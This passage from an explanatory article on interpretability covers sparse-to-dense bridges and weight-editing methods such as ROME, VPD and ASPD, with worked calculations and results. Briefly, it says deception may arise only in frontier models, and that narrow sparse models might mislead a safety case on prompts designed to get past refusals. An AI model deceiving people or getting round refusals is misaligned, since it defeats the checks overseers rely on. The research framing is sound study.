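| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | The step from concepts to token scores | 4% of parameters, plus the labelling of the training text |

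Among the three designs that require training a new model, those that make more of the computation readable take more compute. Steerling-8B takes relatively little, but its concept layer explains only the last step. Weight-sparse training lets people follow a calculation from input to output, but it takes too much compute to use for a commercial model. The decompositions take little enough compute to try on existing models of useful size, but in models larger than GPT-2 small, researchers have tested them on only one matrix at a time.

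None of these figures includes the time needed to understand the parts. If ASPD used 36,864 components for each matrix, the number it used in Qwen-3-8B, a model with 36 layers and six matrices per layer would have about 8 million components to label. Language models could do much of the labeling, but someone would still have to work out how the components combine.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

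Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to study dense ones, which take less compute. They train a sparse model alongside a dense model that has already been trained, and connect the two with "bridges" before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. A bridge is like a sparse autoencoder whose units are the residual channels of another working model.

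The sparse model learns to predict text, and the bridges learn to translate accurately in both directions. The two models are also trained to work in combination. For example, the dense model runs its first two layers, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. The final prediction should match the dense model's own prediction, as measured by KL divergence. If each model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, there are 256 ways to divide the layers between them. The researchers train only on divisions with a single switch from one model to the other.

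The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks in four-layer models. In the first, the sparse model had a channel that indicated whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. For a string that began with a double quotation mark, they calculated the change that would make this channel indicate a single one. They translated the change through a bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

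The second task was to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. Changing the matching channel also made the dense model more likely to predict a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

These results show that a readable channel in one model can correspond to a direction that matters in another. The dense model may still calculate the answer differently, because two models could represent the type of quotation mark similarly but use different circuits to find it. The bridges also train on the dense model's predictions, so they may learn to correct for differences between the models, as some transcoders learned to correct for one another's errors. The experiment, which Gao and colleagues call preliminary, changed activations but didn't examine the dense model's weights.

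### A readable model below the frontier

Because a readable frontier model is out of reach, Gao and colleagues propose a series of sparse models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers would study these models in detail and then look for the same kinds of circuits in frontier models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use sparse models to develop methods for interpreting weights. Researchers could apply these methods to dense models once somebody finds good units for them.

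This plan assumes that sparse and dense models of different sizes solve problems in similar ways. There is a little evidence for this, since sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly and both make mistakes on long nested lists. But the models in these comparisons were small and of similar ability. An ability that appears only in models more capable than GPT-3 would have no counterpart in a sparse model at GPT-3's level. Some of the behaviour people most want to check, such as long-term planning or deception, may appear only in those models.

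A sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would also be a large step from the present models. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, thousands of times the number of nonzero weights in any sparse model that is still interpretable. At the current overhead, training the sparse model would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training GPT-3, and the overhead might change with scale. Even if the plan succeeded, Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, so people would probably need automated tools to understand them. They also accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, as 1a3orn predicted, a better design would not help much.

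Their other proposal is to explain only part of a frontier model, by training a sparse model and its bridges only on text about one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. This should take much less compute than covering everything the frontier model can do, and they think it could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. But training would only require the sparse model to match the frontier model on that narrow range of text. It could match the frontier model on ordinary requests that the frontier model refuses and still behave differently on a prompt designed to get past the refusal, where accuracy matters most to a safety case.

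## Whether reading weights makes them editable

Anyone who knows what a weight does should be able to predict how changing it will affect the model's behaviour. Editing is therefore a practical test of whether a component or circuit has been understood, since a component can have a recognisable topic but no predictable effect. The edit has to be worked out from a reading of the weights, because ordinary training can change behaviour without one.

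### Writing a new fact into a matrix

The best-known edits change facts a model has learned. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examines where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle.

Meng and colleagues started with activations, using a method called causal tracing. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name so that the model could no longer recognise it, then restored individual activations from a normal run to see which ones recovered the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the name, regained 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs regained up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs up to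 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory. The key is the full vector of neuron activations, and the value is the layer's output. (Geva and colleagues had instead given each neuron its own key and value.)

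Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME records the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" after 50 short pieces of random text, and averages them to get the key k. It then uses gradient descent to search for a value v that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject stays a landmark. The weights don't change during this search. Finally, ROME replaces the matrix W with

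W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C records how active the neurons are, and which are active together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is a rank-one matrix, and multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. Of the many changes that would do this, ROME's formula gives the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys least.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and one output number, with W = (2, 0) and C = [4, 0; 0, 1], so the first neuron is typically twice as active as the second. The key (1, 1) gives an output of 2, and we want 7. Then C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), Λ is 5 / 1.25 = 4, and the update is (1, 4). The new matrix, (3, 4), gives 7. Most of the change is to the second neuron's weight, because ordinary text activates that neuron less.

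But the key (0, 1), which used to give 0, now gives 4. Suppose this key belongs to another subject and we make a second edit to restore its output. The matrix becomes (3, 0), and the first key gives 3 instead of 7, so repairing the side effect undoes most of the original edit. The matrix (7, 0) would give both intended outputs, but ROME makes one edit at a time and doesn't protect earlier ones. Meng and some of the same colleagues designed a successor, MEMIT, which edits many facts together and spreads each change over several layers.

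### What an edited model gets right

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built. They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also checked paraphrases of the prompt, and prompts about similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | New answer preferred on paraphrases | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
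|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

ROME is the only method here that does well in all three columns. This is better evidence than the first column alone, because any method can force one answer to one prompt. But the scores did not reflect some of the damage. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts from edited models tended to find ROME's more consistent with the new fact but less fluent than those from the limited fine-tuning.

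One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then wrote that he had worked with "a fellow physician" and was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, a mistake it also made before the edit. The vaccine claim fits Curie's new profession, but the edit didn't specify it, and nobody could have predicted it from the update. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts that are probably false.

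ROME's edits also work in only one direction. They change what the model outputs about a subject, but don't automatically update the rest of its knowledge. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. A person who came to believe the Space Needle was in Paris would stop naming it as a Seattle landmark.

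### Where a fact is and where to change it

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But they compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact to a layer predicts how well editing that layer will change the fact.

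The experiment used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already knew. For each fact, the researchers ran causal tracing and then tried editing it with ROME in each of nine layers. They scored each edit by dividing the rise in the false answer's probability by the largest possible rise. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5.

In layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, edit success and tracing effects were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

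These figures alone could be misleading, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, as well as other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which closely resembles the tracing procedure itself. Even then, ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better.

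Hase and colleagues hypothesize that an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact because it overrides what other layers contribute. The residual stream is a sum, so if layers 16 to 18 together give "Seattle" a lead of 6 over "Paris", an edit to layer 6 that eventually adds 10 to the score of "Paris" will reverse the answer without changing those layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If they are right, the weights that produced the old answer may still be in the model, which matters to anyone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge and not just correct a mistake.

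The finding weakens the common argument in interpretability research that a successful edit confirms where a mechanism is. It is less informative about whether reading weights helps with editing, because causal tracing locates information in activations rather than weights, and the researchers restored activations across five adjacent layers at a time. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point.

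ROME doesn't depend much on reading the weights either. It finds v by optimisation, so nobody has to know what v represents or what the surrounding weights do. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests editing methods on moral judgements, runs ROME in a software library's default layer and skips the tracing. The formula works on any matrix that can serve as a memory, so *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) can apply the same update to Mamba, which isn't a transformer. ROME is more like training on one example, with a good rule for limiting side effects, than like an edit based on understanding the weights.

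### Redirecting one component by hand

Parameter decomposition allows a stricter test, because researchers can choose both halves of the change by reading the weights. Braun and colleagues tried to edit the four-layer model they had decomposed with VPD so that every emoticon would become a surprised face. After the ":" in ":)" or the "X" in "XD", the model would predict "o". Most colons aren't part of emoticons, so the edit has to use the model's existing representation of the context instead of changing the prediction after every colon.

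Six components in the third layer's second MLP matrix were active on the first characters of emoticons and almost nowhere else. The researchers picked one of them, with read direction V and write direction U, and changed the matrix to

W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ,

where û is the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to "o", scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. This removes the old write direction and puts −αû in its place. (Captions in the paper describe adding the new direction to U, but the text and the formula replace it.) The minus sign is there because this component's reading, V·x, is negative on emoticons. If the reading is −2 and α is 3, the component now writes 6 units in the direction of "o". If the reading is 0, it writes nothing.

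Two measures of side effects use KL divergence to compare the edited model's predictions with the original's. One covers the 20 tokens on either side of each token where the component matters, because an imprecise edit is most likely to cause damage there. The other covers all tokens in a sample of the whole dataset, except those where the component matters.

For comparison, Braun and colleagues trained adapters using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that freezes a matrix and trains a small low-rank matrix to add to it. They trained the adapters to predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon and penalized changes to predictions in the surrounding text. Adapters trained on 947 examples achieved a better balance than the hand edit on both measures. Adapters trained on only 10 examples did better than the hand edit on the surrounding text, the kind of text they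 had trained on, but not across the whole dataset.

The edit clearly raised the probability of "o", as the researchers had predicted from the component's two directions. They call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated components. They also say this was the first readable edit they tried. Some of the side effects may occur, they add, because one more layer acts on the stream before the output. A direction that did not disturb that layer might work better.

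The researchers' measure of success is also limited, because they recorded the probability of "o" only on tokens where the edited component is active. If one of the other five components handles an emoticon that this one misses, the model may complete it as before and the score won't fall. If the component is active on something that isn't an emoticon, an unwanted "o" there counts as a success. The results show that the researchers could control what the component does, but not how completely they changed the way the model writes emoticons.

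The adapters in the comparison also benefited from the decomposition. The researchers found the 947 training examples by looking for tokens where the component mattered. Without the decomposition, they would have needed another way to label examples, which would be easy for emoticons but harder for behaviour that has no fixed spelling.

### Deleting components in larger models

Cao and colleagues tested edits in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They deleted components that ASPD had found in one matrix of each model, instead of redirecting them, and measured the effect on features rather than on the text the model produces.

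They chose a target feature from the sparse autoencoder they had trained on the matrix's output. To find the components that most affect this feature, they multiplied each component's average contribution, on tokens where the feature is active, by the overlap between the component's write direction and the direction the autoencoder uses to detect the feature. They then subtracted between 1 and 50 of the top components from the stored matrix and ran the edited matrix on a million tokens. They scored each edit by its localization, which is the change in the target feature divided by the total change in all features. They repeated this for 50 targets and compared the results with those from deleting randomly chosen components.

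| Localization (ratio to random deletions) | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.040 (3.1) | 0.013 (2.7) | 0.053 (6.7) |
| Transcoder for the same matrix | 0.049 (3.0) | 0.012 (4.3) | 0.050 (2.5) |
| VPD | 0.017 (0.9) | 0.004 (0.5) | 0.020 (0.9) |

Cao and colleagues emphasise how ASPD's edits compare with random ones. On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as concentrated on the target, and 11.1 times when they edited for sets of up to 50 features. These are real improvements, but a score of 0.053 means that about 95% of the total change fell on features nobody meant to alter. Each of the thousands of other features may have changed only a little, but the edits were still far from changing only the target.

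The ratios also exaggerate ASPD's lead over the transcoder. On Qwen-3-8B, the two methods' edits were about equally concentrated on the target, with scores of 0.053 and 0.050. ASPD has the higher ratio because deleting random ASPD components affected the target less.

Editing is also difficult because the switches that turn ASPD's components on and off exist only in the decomposition. The stored matrix has none, so subtracting a component changes the output wherever the input has any overlap with that component's read direction. Suppose the component for news organisations has a reading of 1.5 at some unrelated word, where it is off. According to the decomposition, deleting it should change nothing there, but subtracting it from the matrix changes the output at that word by 1.5 times the write direction. Cao and colleagues' score covers only tokens where a target feature is active, so it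 would miss much of this damage.

VPD's training, which removes inactive components, should avoid this problem, yet in these tests its edits were no better than random, though the runs may have been poor. In further tests, adding random removals to the transcoder's training made its edits on Qwen-3-8B less concentrated, lowering the score from 0.050 to 0.018. But leaving the removals out of a version of VPD that also trained on the matrix's output lowered the score from 0.021 to 0.001. It is unclear whether training for removability makes components in large models easier to edit.

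Edits to GPT-2 small gave a clearer result because the researchers were testing a specific mechanism. When the model completes a sentence ending "John gave a drink to", one attention head finds the repeated name so that later heads can avoid it. Cao and colleagues identified a query component and a key component that seemed to produce this head's attention pattern, and removed the pair from the stored weights. Attention to the repeated name fell sharply. This confirms that the two components help direct the head's attention, but not that they control which name the model chooses.

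### Edits in networks that are easier to read

If readable weights are easier to edit, weight-sparse models should be a good place to see it. The simplest edit is to set one weight to zero, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions in effect forecast where that edit will change the model's predictions. The descriptions held up for a larger share of weights in sparse models than in dense ones, but they don't specify what the model will predict after the edit.

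The last weight in the circuit for closing strings writes the type of quotation mark to channel 83. If an engineer reversed that weight's sign, the model should close double-quoted strings with single quotes, and vice versa. Any other part of the model that reads channel 83 would also receive the wrong type. In a sparse model, the engineer could list and inspect those parts before making the change, but in a dense model the list would include nearly every later neuron.

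A network with only one bilinear layer can be edited exactly. Let e be one of the eigenvectors that responded to stray pixels in Pearce and colleagues' image classifiers. If its eigenvalue for a particular digit is λ, it contributes λ(e·x)² to that digit's score on input x. An engineer could add a neuron whose two weight vectors both equal e, so that its value is (e·x)², and connect it to that digit's score with a weight of −λ. This cancels the unwanted term on every image and leaves the other digits' scores unchanged, though it might not make the classifier more accurate. In a deeper network, later layers would also respond to the change, and this calculation doesn't cover their response.

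### Editing, steering and fine-tuning

Editing, steering and fine-tuning can all make a model produce more text about a subject or a different answer. The differences between them are clearest in a single matrix W with input x.

| Method | Output | How people choose the change |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Wx + s | They pick a direction s and add it while the model runs |
| Rank-one edit | Wx + (v·x)u | They calculate or read off the directions u and v |
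| Fine-tuning | Wx + Dx | Training on examples determines the matrix D |

Steering usually adds the same vector whatever the input, as in the Golden Gate Bridge example and in Steerling-8B. An edit to the weights, by contrast, has an effect only when the input overlaps with v. The emoticon edit relies on this, because its read direction responds to a colon in an emoticon and hardly at all to other colons. Steering is normally temporary, although an engineer could make it permanent by adding s to the layer's bias.

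The weight changes made by edits and by fine-tuning can look the same. A LoRA adapter is a low-rank matrix, and so is the change that Braun and colleagues made by hand, so the form of such a matrix doesn't show whether a person designed it or training produced it. A readable edit differs from fine-tuning in that somebody can say what the change responds to and what it writes, and can predict its effects from that. ROME falls between the two, because its key has a clear meaning but gradient descent finds its value.

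Fine-tuning should be the first choice when developers have good examples and care only about the result. In the emoticon test, fine-tuning on fewer than a thousand short examples beat the hand edit. It is also as easy to reverse as an edit, since developers can remove the adapter.

Braun and colleagues think a readable edit may be worth having when correctly labelled examples are hard to get, or when people need to understand the change. The adapters trained on 10 examples illustrate the first case. Training penalised them only for damage to the text it included, and their advantage disappeared on the rest of the dataset. Developers who discover a rare fault may have only a few examples of it and may not know what else a fix should leave unchanged.

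The second case matters when somebody has to approve the change. A reviewer can check a claim that a component reads emoticons and now writes "o" by looking at where the component is active and which tokens its new direction promotes. For an adapter, the reviewer relies mainly on test results, which cover only the inputs someone thought to test. If a readable edit changes predictions where the component was supposed to be irrelevant, the researchers also learn that their reading was wrong.

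Reading weights can also help with training. Braun and colleagues used one component to find 947 places where the model was about to complete an emoticon, and the adapters trained on them did better than the edit to the component itself. A developer who wanted only the best result could use the decomposition to find examples, then train on them with gradient descent.
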